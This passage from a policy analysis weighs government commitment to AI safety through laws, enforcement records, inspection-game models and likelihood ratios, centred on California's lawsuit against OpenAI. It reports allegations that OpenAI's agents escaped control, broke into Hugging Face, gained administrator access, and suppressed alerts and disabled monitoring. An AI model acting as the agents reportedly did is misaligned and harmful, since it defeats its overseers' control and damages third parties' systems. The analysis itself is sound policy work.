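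Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to take reasonable care against catastrophe and to be able to shut a model down, and it would have let the attorney general ask a court to order changes. SB 53 emphasized publishing and reporting. Several large developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so most of the new burden came from the duty to follow them.

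### What stays hidden until 2027

Companies publish their frameworks and their release reports, but incident reports and reports from employees are not public, and journalists cannot obtain them under California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information about incidents, and the attorney general must do the same for the employee reports.

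In early December 2026, an observer therefore couldn't know whether the office had received no incident reports or fifty. The 2027 report will help, but it may not show which company reported what, how late each incident report was, or how officials responded. Until then, the best available check is to compare a company's published framework with what it later admits it did.

### From investigation to lawsuit

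In February 2026, the press reported that Bonta's office was building a unit to enforce AI rules and that a watchdog group had complained about an OpenAI release. These could be the first entries in California's record, but only as unconfirmed reports, and neither is an act of enforcement.

The formal record begins after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarising a Politico report, notes that Bonta had helped to clear OpenAI's corporate restructuring a year earlier. In return, the company signed a binding agreement with safety commitments, including an internal committee to review each model. Bonta therefore had a personal stake in whether OpenAI behaved safely.

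The California Attorney General's office served a subpoena, a binding demand for information, on 30 September, according to its announcement dated the next day, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Some later press accounts put the subpoena in October.

Bonta sued on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI removed safeguards from its models during testing, missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped, and learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. He also alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

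Bonta's office said the company had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the company reported these cases itself, and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. An agent that briefly reached a website it should not have visited might count as one.

The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. Bonta says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). If that is true, the lawsuit may partly be a way to get documents, since a court can force both sides to disclose evidence. OpenAI disputes Bonta's account. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, called its work since the attack "extensive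 and transparent" and said the company would keep sharing information with Bonta's office, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | 16 November 2026; subpoena 30 September; investigation announced by 6 September |
| Authority | Attorney General of California |
| Legal basis | Unfair Competition Law; public nuisance |
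| Target and nationality | OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group; American, based in San Francisco |
| Type of risk | Cyberattacks and loss of control |
| Step reached | Lawsuit |
| Trigger | Attack on Hugging Face, already public |
| Outcome | No ruling when the press reported the filing |

The lawsuit is most comparable to formal proceedings on the escalation ladder. The European Commission can fine a company itself after hearing its defence, and the company may then appeal, whereas California's attorney general has to persuade a judge before OpenAI pays anything. His complaint states its facts "on information and belief", a standard American formula for allegations the plaintiff expects to prove later. Bonta sued about ten weeks after announcing an investigation, while the Commission had not opened proceedings four months after its powers began. Part of that difference is procedural, because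 suing requires less proof at the start than a European decision does.

### The laws Bonta used

The cover page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance. Neither the cover page nor the introduction cites SB 53. The penalties also suggest that SB 53 is not one of the claims. According to IBTimes UK, the state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and that figure comes from the Unfair Competition Law.

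SB 53 could still support the state's case. The Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, and a plaintiff can prove an unlawful practice by showing that the business broke another statute. The state could rely on SB 53 for this without citing it on the cover page, so ruling that out would require searching the detailed allegations for its section numbers. Bonta could also ask the court to let him add a claim under SB 53 later.

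The older laws let the attorney general seek court orders, while under SB 53 he can seek only money for a breach. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that he wants a court to make OpenAI develop and test its models safely. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a judge can order a business to change its conduct, and a judge who finds a public nuisance can order the defendant to end it.

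The financial comparison is less clear. At $2,500 each, 400 violations would equal one maximum penalty under SB 53. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as a single violation by each of the two OpenAI companies, the total would be only $400,000. The state could argue that each customer OpenAI misled counts as a separate violation, which could make the total far higher.

SB 53's definitions may have been another obstacle. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury, one from stolen or altered model weights and the other from loss of control. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, and nobody has reported harm on that scale from the attack on Hugging Face.

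The fourth kind requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Bonta notes that OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and turn off monitoring, according to the Associated Press. That finding may come closer to a reportable incident under SB 53 than the better-known attack does. Much would depend on whether the agents had deceived anyone or had only been able to.

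A claim that OpenAI broke its own published framework would avoid these obstacles, because SB 53 penalises such a breach even if nobody is hurt. Bonta makes a very similar allegation, that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies", but does not claim a breach of the framework. He may not have enough documents to show that a breach of internal policy was also a breach of the framework, or he may have thought a jury would more easily understand a claim about misleading the public. A framework claim would have been the most natural first use of SB 53, so its absence is some evidence that the new law is hard to use.

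The nuisance claim also has problems. A public nuisance must affect a community or a considerable number of people, and the main victim here was one company. The state points to the potential harm to everyone who relies on connected computers, and argues that this outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. OpenAI could reply that it has since strengthened its safeguards, so a court has nothing left to stop, but the further incidents since July would weaken that reply.

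A foreign observer who looked only for cases under SB 53 would miss this lawsuit, the strongest act by any American state on severe AI risk. Crediting SB 53 with the lawsuit would also be a mistake, since a state with no AI law could have brought a similar case. The lawsuit is evidence about Bonta's willingness to act, and adds very little to what the passage of SB 53 had already shown about the legislature's willingness.

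California used an older law to ask a court for changes in how OpenAI tests its models, which suggests that a country without an AI statute may still be able to act. Most legal systems have ordinary rules on fraud, nuisance and negligence, though these usually apply after harm has occurred. They would not oblige a developer to publish a safety framework or report a near miss, which California needed SB 53 to require.

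Four days before Bonta sued, several non-profits and the consumer group Public Citizen sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same older law. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they argue that these companies have no realistic plan to prevent harm from systems that they neither fully understand nor reliably control. Private plaintiffs can't seek SB 53's penalties, so the Unfair Competition Law was an obvious alternative, although it generally requires them to have lost money or property. Their lawsuit doesn't belong in California's enforcement record, since no official brought it. It also came too late to have prompted Bonta's case, which followed more than two months of investigation.

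### A case against a company of California's own

The lawsuit meets the test of severe risk better than any European or Chinese act so far. It concerns autonomous agents that escaped their developer's control and attacked other people's computers, and its introduction quotes current and former OpenAI employees on "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". But an attorney general who did not take talk of catastrophe seriously would also have reason to sue a company whose software had broken into other organisations.

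Unlike the Commission when it questions American companies, California bears a real part of the burden of its own case. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* cites an August report that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to budget projections, this money is helping to turn a state deficit of several billion dollars into a surplus. The article is inconsistent about California's share of American venture capital, putting it at about 90% but also at three times that of all the other states combined, which would be about 75%. On either figure, AI investment is too important for the state to treat a quarrel with OpenAI lightly.

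However, the attorney general does not write the budget. Californians elect him separately from the governor, and suing an AI company after a summer of alarming incidents may win him votes even if the state loses revenue. Measuring the whole state's commitment also requires checking whether the governor and legislature pay for lawyers and technical experts to support the case or try to reconcile with the company.

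No law required Bonta to sue, but like the Commission, he was under public pressure to act. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack in July, and other attorneys general were already demanding answers. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a joint letter arguing that OpenAI may have broken consumer protection and privacy laws. A case over a danger that only Bonta's own investigators had found would be better evidence of commitment.

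OpenAI objects that the state has singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta said in September that his office was examining both OpenAI and Anthropic, but the lawsuit names only OpenAI. The state may have legitimate reasons for this, since only OpenAI's agents had broken through a barrier and the company allegedly withheld information from investigators. OpenAI's complaint would deserve more weight if the inquiry into Anthropic showed that it did the same things and answered questions no better.

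OpenAI also reportedly asked California in August to strengthen SB 53. The request may be sincere, but a company that already does most of what a law requires loses little from a stricter version, and may gain if its rivals have more to change. If legislators strengthen SB 53, the amendments that OpenAI and the other developers opposed will be the best evidence of the state's commitment to AI safety.

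Suppose, for illustration, that 50% of state governments committed to AI safety would have sued in these circumstances, and 20% of uncommitted ones. The likelihood ratio is then 2.5, which raises a neutral observer's estimate that California is committed from 50% to about 71%. By these figures, the lawsuit is stronger evidence of commitment than the Commission's safety questions, and somewhat weaker than formal proceedings that the Commission might open on disputed legal ground. A judgment against OpenAI would change the estimate less than one might expect, since it would mostly show that the state's lawyers had a good case. A quiet settlement that left OpenAI's testing unchanged would lower the estimate.

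### Other states

| State | Law | When it takes effect | State action on AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | RAISE Act, on safety and incident reporting by frontier developers | 1 January 2027 | None possible under the Act in 2026 |
| Illinois | Amendment to the Human Rights Act (HB 3773), on discrimination by AI in employment | 1 January 2026 | None among the actions described here |
| Texas | Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which bans AI built to encourage self-harm or crime, among other uses | 1 January 2026 | Lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in October 2026, under consumer protection law |
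| Colorado | SB 24-205, on discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending | Legislators moved the date from 1 February to 30 June 2026 | None among the actions described here |

Of these four laws, only New York's is mainly about severe risk. It resembles SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of 15 days. Colorado has postponed its law once, so an observer should check its current effective date before drawing conclusions from the lack of cases there.

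Texas follows the same pattern as California. The state has a new AI law, but its case against OpenAI is based on consumer protection, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. The suit alleges that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children. Florida had sued OpenAI on 1 June under laws on trade practices, negligence and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*.

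Then, on 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued the company. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found long identical passages in the eight complaints, and the states share the same lawyers. An observer should treat the suits as one campaign, because joining a prepared case takes much less effort than building one.

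Including California's, states have filed eleven lawsuits against OpenAI. Reuters calls California's the first that any state has brought over the agents' cyberattacks. The other ten concern its chatbot's effects on users. The states that filed them may care a great deal about children and still have no view on whether AI could escape human control, so counting all eleven as action on severe risk would badly overstate how many states have shown concern about it.

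Reuters reports that some members of Congress have proposed a bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to independent security audits. While it remains a proposal, it is weak evidence of the national government's commitment.

States pass and enforce their own laws, and the national government may oppose what they do. In 2025 Congress considered banning states from enforcing any AI rules for ten years, and rejected the idea only after objections from officials such as the California Attorney General. A foreign ministry negotiating with Washington is therefore dealing with a government that did not bring California's lawsuit, cannot promise that the state will continue it, and might prefer that the state drop it.

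## How to read a record with no penalties in it

By early December 2026, neither the European Commission nor California's attorney general had announced a penalty under their new rules for the most advanced AI models. A record with no penalties may mean that companies are obeying the law, that the regulator's powers are too new to have led to any, that breaches are going undetected, or that the regulator does not want to act.

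| Cause | What an outsider would see |
|---|---|
| Companies obey | They changed their conduct around the time the law took effect, and independent checks find few breaches |
| The power is new | Other regulators were just as quiet at the same age, while this one is hiring, sending requests and publishing guidance |
| Breaches go undetected | Journalists, auditors or accidents reveal breaches that the regulator missed; it inspects little and receives few complaints |
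| The regulator does not want to act | It knows about breaches and leaves them alone, although it has the staff and uses its powers under other laws |

Several of these signs fit more than one cause. A regulator that receives no complaints may be supervising honest companies, or its complaints line may not work. The quickest way to tell is to have someone independent of both the regulator and the companies check what the companies are doing. The causes also overlap, since a lack of inspectors may be the government's choice.

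It also helps to check whether the record leaves out other kinds of enforcement. *X fined €120m for breach of EU's Digital Services Act* (Brandstätter and Newman, 2025) reports that on the day in December 2025 when the European Commission fined X, it also secured legally binding promises from TikTok to make its advertising more transparent. A list of fines would leave TikTok out. China's published record likewise leaves out the filings that the CAC sends back.

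### Why better enforcement can mean fewer fines

If companies expect inspections, fewer of them break the rules, and inspectors find less to punish. Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, analysed this as a game between criminals and the police in which each side's best choice depends on the other's. Game theorists call it the inspection game.

Suppose that a company saves €2 million by skipping a required safety test if nobody inspects it, and ends up €18 million worse off if the regulator catches it. An inspection costs the regulator one unit of effort, and catching a breach is worth five units to it. If the regulator inspected nobody, every company would skip the test. If it inspected everybody, no company would, and the inspections would be a waste. The two sides settle where neither can do better by changing:

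share of companies inspected = gain from the breach ÷ (gain from the breach + loss if caught)

share of companies in breach = cost of an inspection ÷ value of catching a breach

Here the regulator inspects 10% of companies (2 ÷ 20), and 20% of companies (1 ÷ 5) skip the test. If it picks companies at random, it makes ten inspections per hundred companies and finds two breaches on average.

| Case | Companies in breach | Inspections per 100 companies | Fines per 100 companies |
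|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 10 | 2 |
| The regulator values catching a breach twice as much | 10% | 10 | 1 |
| The company loses €38 million if caught | 20% | 5 | 1 |

In the second case the regulator cares more about safety, and both breaches and fines fall by half. A foreign observer who counted fines would think this regulator had become less committed. In the third case the fines also fall by half, but the companies behave no better, because the regulator has responded to the larger penalty by inspecting less.

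The third case is the surprising result in Tsebelis's title. The economist Gary Becker concluded in 1968 that the best deterrent is a maximum penalty with minimum effort on detection. Spengler (2012), who applies the game to bribery, notes that a higher penalty lowers one of the two probabilities in Tsebelis's version and leaves the other constant. According to Spengler, Tsebelis showed that Becker's conclusion holds only when one considers the offender's decision alone.

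Other researchers dispute the claim that penalties have no effect. Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, split the game's payoffs into smaller parts, rebuilt them using empirical studies, and found that the severity of punishment may affect offending. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) re-examines the question for populations of limited size, using evolutionary game theory, which models how behaviour spreads or dies out over time. A model of a small population may suit AI better than the classical game, since only about ten companies train the most advanced models.

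An observer of AI law doesn't need to settle this dispute. The number of fines depends on both how often the regulator inspects and how often companies break the rules, so it can't measure either one alone. Knowing the number of inspections makes it much easier to separate the two. In the table, the second and third regulators impose the same number of fines, but the second finds a breach in one inspection in ten and the third in one in five. This comparison works only if both regulators choose which companies to inspect at random and recognise breaches.

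Fines are also rarer because there are so few frontier developers. With ten companies instead of a hundred, and one round of the game a year, the regulator in the second case would impose a fine about once a decade. These figures are invented, and after the summer of 2026 few people would assume that only 10% of frontier developers are in breach. But a sound regulator of a very small industry could still go years without fining anyone.

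### How much a period of silence should count

Silence becomes more informative as it lasts. Suppose that a regulator committed to AI safety takes its first formal action at a constant rate of *a* per month, and an uncommitted one at a lower rate *b*. The average wait is then 1 ÷ *a* months for the committed regulator and 1 ÷ *b* for the other. The probability that the committed regulator has done nothing after *t* months is exp(−*at*), where exp is the exponential function, and for the uncommitted one it is exp(−*bt*). Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio of the silence:

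likelihood ratio after *t* months = exp(−(*a* − *b*)*t*)

The table below starts from even odds and uses average waits of 24 months for a committed regulator and 120 months for an uncommitted one. All its figures are illustrative.

| Months of silence | Committed regulators still silent | Uncommitted regulators still silent | Likelihood ratio | Estimate that the government is committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
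| 4 | 85% | 97% | 0.88 | 47% |
| 12 | 61% | 90% | 0.67 | 40% |
| 24 | 37% | 82% | 0.45 | 31% |
| 60 | 8% | 61% | 0.14 | 12% |

Four months without a penalty should barely change anyone's mind, since most committed regulators would not have issued one by then either. Two years without one is a substantial reason for doubt, and after five years an observer would need a good explanation to keep believing that the government cares about AI safety.

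The result depends heavily on the assumed waits. If committed regulators acted after 12 months on average, 24 months of silence would lower the estimate to 14% instead of 31%. If uncommitted regulators acted after 48 months on average, perhaps because they wanted the publicity, the estimate would be 38%. Anyone using the formula should therefore write down both waits before looking at the record, so that they aren't tempted to choose waits that give a comfortable answer.

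The formula also assumes that at least one company broke the rules. If there is a 30% chance that none did in the first two years, whatever the regulator was like, the estimate after 24 months without a penalty rises to 39%. When a breach is publicly known, the formula's lower figure is fairer.

"First formal action" also needs a definition. The AI Office sent its first binding requests for information about three weeks after its powers began. In early December 2026, the record still contained no action at the higher steps of the escalation ladder, and the expected wait is different for each of those steps.

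### How long earlier EU digital laws took

Three earlier laws give some idea of what to expect in Europe. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applied from 25 May 2018, and about eight months later, in January 2019, France's data protection authority fined Google €50 million under it.

The Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest technology companies use their market power, took longer. In March 2024 the European Commission began investigating Apple's App Store rules and Meta's "pay or consent" model, according to European Interest's *European Commission fines Apple and Meta for breaching the Digital Markets Act*. The investigations opened very soon after the duties became binding (Steptoe, *The Commission's First Noncompliance Decisions Under the DMA*). The Commission sent the companies its preliminary findings in June and July 2024, and on 23 April 2025 it fined Apple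 €500 million and Meta €200 million. Apple had stopped app developers from freely telling customers about offers elsewhere, and Meta had not offered a version of its service that used less personal data (Munch, 2025, *European Commission fines Apple and Meta for not complying with the DMA*).

The Digital Services Act took the longest to produce a first fine. The Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, two years after opening its investigation, according to *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros* (2025), an Associated Press report carried by PBS. That was 27 months after the duties on the largest platforms began to apply in August 2023. Goodwin's *EC Issues First Non-Compliance Fine Under the DSA* (2025) dates X's strictest duties from its designation as a very large platform in April 2023, which would make the wait 31 months.

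| Law | Start | First formal proceedings by the Commission | First major fine | Wait for the fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | May 2018 | Does not apply; national authorities enforce it | January 2019 | 8 months |
| Digital Markets Act | March 2024 | March 2024 | April 2025 | 13 months |
| Digital Services Act | August 2023 | December 2023 | December 2025 | 27 months |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2026 | None by early December 2026 | None by early December 2026 | 4 months so far |

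The lack of a fine under the AI Act after four months is not evidence about the Commission's commitment, because none of the earlier laws had led to a major fine that early either. The first major fine would come in September 2027 at the pace of the Digital Markets Act, or in November 2028 at the pace of the Digital Services Act.

The Commission opened its first formal proceedings within weeks under the Digital Markets Act and within about four months under the Digital Services Act. It had opened none under the AI Act at the same stage, although unnamed sources told Bloomberg that it planned to do so in December or January. If it does, it will be only slightly behind its own precedent. If there are still none by the summer of 2027, the comparison will look bad for the Commission.

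AI cases may go more slowly because the breaches may be harder to see. UKE's *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025), a notice from the Polish regulator, describes one of X's breaches as selling a blue "verification" badge that did not confirm who held the account. Anyone with a browser could see that, as they could see Apple's App Store rules, but a developer's failure to assess a risk may be visible only in its internal documents. However, the AI Office had spent a year in informal contact with developers before its powers began, which may save it some time.

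These precedents also show a weakness in the formula. It uses a constant rate, so a fine is as likely in the first month as in the twentieth, but no regulator can investigate a company, hear its defence and fine it within a month. A simple correction for fines is to count only the months after the eighth, because the shortest of the three waits was eight months. Twenty-four months without a fine then count as sixteen, and the estimate falls from 50% to 37% instead of 31%.

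The three laws are a small and favourable sample, since all of them led to large fines. A law that has never been enforced has no waiting time to measure. Of the 87 countries in Bhattacharya and Daouk's study that had banned insider trading, 49 had never prosecuted anyone for it. An average wait of 120 months for uncommitted governments may therefore be too short.

### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

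New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-measured example of an AI law with very little enforcement, though it concerns discrimination, not severe risk. It applies to software that scores or ranks people for hiring or promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for racial and gender bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool. The city enacted the law in late 2021 and began to enforce it in July 2023, after two delays. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can impose penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

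*Null Compliance* (2024) examined what employers did in the first months by having 155 Cornell University students act as job seekers between 24 October and 9 November 2023. The students looked for bias audits and notices from 391 employers, chosen at random from a list of 511 that were mostly recruiters of recent Cornell graduates. Each student had up to 30 minutes per employer to search its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages, but did not apply for a job. The researchers then checked the students' findings, and Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, emailed the employers to ask whether anything was missing.

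| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

The study explains why we can't conclude that 95% of employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit might not use the kind of tool the law covers. It may not know about the law, may have decided that its tool falls outside it, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have paid for an audit and kept the results private, or put them where nobody can find them. Employers may also email the notice to candidates, where the students could not see it. Some of these explanations are clearly breaches and others clearly are not, but an outsider can't tell which one applies to a given employer. The study calls this "null compliance".

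The main reason is that the law lets employers judge for themselves whether it applies to them. A tool counts only if it "substantially" assists the decision, for instance because the employer gives its score more weight than any other factor, so two companies can use the same software and have different duties. Of the 26 employers that answered Consumer Reports, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One had stopped using the tools for jobs in New York, so the law changed at least one company's behaviour without a fine.

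The published audits were suspiciously good. American employers often use a rule of thumb that each group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits fell below that line. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market fail the test, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer might well prefer paying the city's penalty, at most $547,500 a year for one violation a day, to publishing figures that could help someone sue it for discrimination.

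When the study appeared, its researchers knew of no complaint to the city under the law, which looked like another sign that there was little to complain about. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The auditors interviewed officials, read the department's procedures and called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the test calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that one caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

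The auditors then repeated the department's review of the bias audits published by 32 companies. The department had found one problem, and the auditors found at least 17 potential problems. Timko and Schmidt report that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the bias auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had published the results. The department had not used its enforcement workbook for these reviews, and had not consulted the city's technology office, although it had an arrangement to do so.

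The 17 problems are probably only a small part of the total. The reviews covered 32 companies, all of which had published an audit and so were the most visibly law-abiding employers in the city. They did not cover the much larger number that had published nothing. The findings were potential violations that nobody had tested in a hearing, and several may have concerned the same company. They still show that the nearly empty record was not mainly the result of companies obeying the law. The law was two years old by the end of the audit period, so its newness does not explain much either.

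That leaves failure to detect and unwillingness to act, and New York had some of both. The misrouted calls and poor reviews were failures of detection. The department's reply to the audit is evidence of how willing it was to act. It said that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It agreed to adopt ten of the thirteen recommendations in full, including better training and closer reviews. But Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to look for breaches without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found.

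Sources disagree about whether the department could have investigated on its own initiative. *Null Compliance* found that the law gives it no power to do so, while the auditors, in Timko and Schmidt's account, found that the law allows this but the department rarely did it. If the auditors are right, the lack of investigations was the department's choice.

The department has been much more active in enforcing the city's law on sick leave and other protected time off. In February 2026 it sent letters about the law to more than 56,000 employers, according to National Law Review's *Are You Ready for a Protected Time Off Law (ESSTA) Enforcement Blitz?* (2026). Officials had calculated from a national survey that between 46% and 63% of employees with access to paid sick leave use it. They treat much lower use at a company as a sign that it is probably breaking the law, and then look for further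 evidence. This is a good method, but it works only because the department knows roughly how much sick leave to expect. It has no similar figure for hiring tools, since nobody knows how many employers use them.

Foreign observers of AI safety laws lack such a benchmark too. When California publishes its first summary of incident reports in 2027, a total of, say, three will be hard to interpret unless someone has estimated how many incidents developers should have reported. Missing documents are easier to notice in frontier AI than in hiring, because they would come from one of ten famous companies. But developers, like New York's employers, can influence whether the strictest duties apply to them, because the EU relies on them to declare how much computing power they used.

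In June 2026, National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) warned employers that quiet enforcement of Local Law 144 did not mean they were safe. The department has since become better equipped. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), the mayor planned to add 71 posts to its staff of 450. WilmerHale also reports that in September the department announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, with an initial budget of $4 million. That month it also reached a $131.5 million settlement with DoorDash over delivery workers' pay. WilmerHale mentions Local Law 144 among the laws the department enforces. If the new division's specialists never look at the problems the auditors found, a lack of resources will no longer be a good explanation for this.

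## Weighing law and enforcement together: a worked judgement

New York's hiring law shows how much a law's application can differ from its text. An official advising a minister still needs one estimate of each government's commitment, based on its laws, enforcement staff, recorded enforcement actions and the absence of such actions. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| | EU | China | California |
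|---|---|---|---|
| Binding duties on severe risk | Assess, reduce and report systemic risks (AI Act, Article 55) | None; guidance only | Publish a safety framework, follow it, report incidents (SB 53) |
| Capacity | 38 people in the AI safety unit | Large for content; little AI expertise of its own | Unknown; press reports of a new AI unit |
| Highest step on severe risk | Requests for information | None known | Lawsuit |
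| Type of risk in the wider record | Severe risks, copyright, sexual images | Rumours, pornography, fraud, harm to minors | Cyberattacks and loss of control |
| Who bears the cost | American developers; the EU risks retaliation | Chinese companies | The state's own AI industry and budget |
| Trigger | Start of the powers; Hugging Face attack | The CAC's campaign plans; user complaints | Hugging Face attack |
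| Age of the power | Four months | Over three years | Eleven months for SB 53; far longer for the laws in the lawsuit |

China's first entry may need updating. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2026 and extended it to AI agents and open-source models. The only source for this here is one news site, and if version 3.0 has the same status as version 2.0, it is still guidance. China's binding rules for chatbots start from other concerns. Article 4 of the CAC's *Provisional Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), also translated as the Interim Measures, opens with a duty to uphold socialist core values, then forbids content that incites subversion or damages the national image.

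### Enforcement given the law

The ratios for a law and its enforcement can be multiplied only if the enforcement ratio is estimated among governments that already have the law, because a government usually has to pass a law before it can enforce it. In the first worked example, the law alone had a ratio of 1.5, and the law and the enforcement step together had a ratio of 6, so the enforcement ratio among governments with the law is 4. Multiplying 6 by 1.5 would give 9 and count the law twice. This mistake inflates the odds by the law's own ratio, so the error is largest for politically difficult laws, whose ratios are highest.

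The same reasoning applies to absences in China. A regulator cannot punish a breach of a duty that no rule imposes. Once an observer has lowered the estimate because China covers weapons and loss of control only in guidance, the lack of cases about them adds little, though it adds something because officials could delay a filing over a dangerous capability without any written duty. The CAC's list of campaign targets and the passage dropped from the filing standard both reflect the same choice, so this section does not give them separate ratios.

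The EU passed its law, then hired staff, then sent developers the safety questions. A regulator with 38 specialists hired to question developers will probably do so whatever its political leaders think. If 90% of committed governments with such a staff would have sent the questions, and 65% of uncommitted ones, the likelihood ratio falls from the earlier 1.6 to about 1.4.

California's lawsuit did not depend on SB 53, but the two are connected because the same voters elect the attorney general and the legislators who passed the law. The earlier ratio of 2.5 was for a state in California's circumstances, including a new AI safety law, so it does not need to be reduced further.

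### The discount for a shared trigger

California's lawsuit and the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic both followed the July attack on Hugging Face. Governments that never cared about the danger also act after a scandal, because voters and journalists expect it.

A simple model gives the size of the discount. Suppose that without a scandal, 40% of committed governments and 4% of uncommitted ones would sue a developer over failures that government investigators had found, a ratio of 10 to 1. A scandal puts every government under pressure, so some that would not otherwise have sued now do.

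| Share pushed to act by public pressure | Committed governments that sue | Uncommitted governments that sue | Ratio | Estimate after a lawsuit, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 4% | 10 | 91% |
| One in six | 50% | 20% | 2.5 | 71% |
| One in three | 60% | 36% | 1.7 | 63% |
| Half | 70% | 52% | 1.3 | 57% |

The second row repeats the ratio for California's lawsuit. Even mild pressure removes most of the evidence, because five times as many uncommitted governments act under it, while the number of committed governments that act barely changes.

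In this model, a government that does not sue has a ratio of about 0.63 in every row, because pressure shrinks both groups of non-suers by the same proportion. A scandal therefore makes suing weaker evidence of commitment, but inaction still counts against a government as much as before.

The discount applies to more of the European record than it first seems. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen convened the scientific panel on 9 October and mentioned loss-of-control incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators. The AI Office's questions followed the panel's advice, but the companies it is known to have questioned about incidents are OpenAI and Anthropic, whose accidents had made headlines worldwide. Questioning Google DeepMind or Meta about a little-known accident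 would be better evidence of commitment.

The November question about models becoming harder to monitor looked more spontaneous. However, the Associated Press reports, citing California's complaint, that OpenAI had published such a finding about a month after its early October disclosures. The Commission was probably reacting to that finding or to coverage of it, although only specialists would have noticed if it had not asked.

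The discount doesn't apply to acts from before July 2026. The EU had hired most of its specialists by then, and Shopifreaks describes a 2025 agreement on safety commitments between Attorney General Rob Bonta and OpenAI. If 65% of committed attorneys general and 50% of uncommitted ones would have insisted on such terms, the ratio is 1.3. The estimate below leaves the agreement out because the account is second-hand, and because the terms may matter less than whether Bonta checked that OpenAI kept them. An inquiry in June would have been much stronger evidence. IBTimes UK reports that California's complaint alleges OpenAI's models had already reached non-public data on Australian government websites that month.

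The questions are evidence about Brussels and the lawsuit is evidence about California, but because both responded to the same accident, they are also not two separate tests of how governments in general behave. An analyst who wants to know whether Western governments would act without an accident still has only one accident to study.

### The estimates and their assumptions

The percentages in the next table are all judgements, and readers can substitute their own. The last column gives a range whose ends are the values a harsh reader and a generous reader might defend.

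| Evidence | Committed governments | Uncommitted governments | Ratio | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: binding duties on systemic risk | 80% | 50% | 1.6 | 1.2 to 2 |
| EU: specialists in place when the powers began | 80% | 40% | 2 | 1.3 to 3 |
| EU: safety questions | 90% | 65% | 1.4 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
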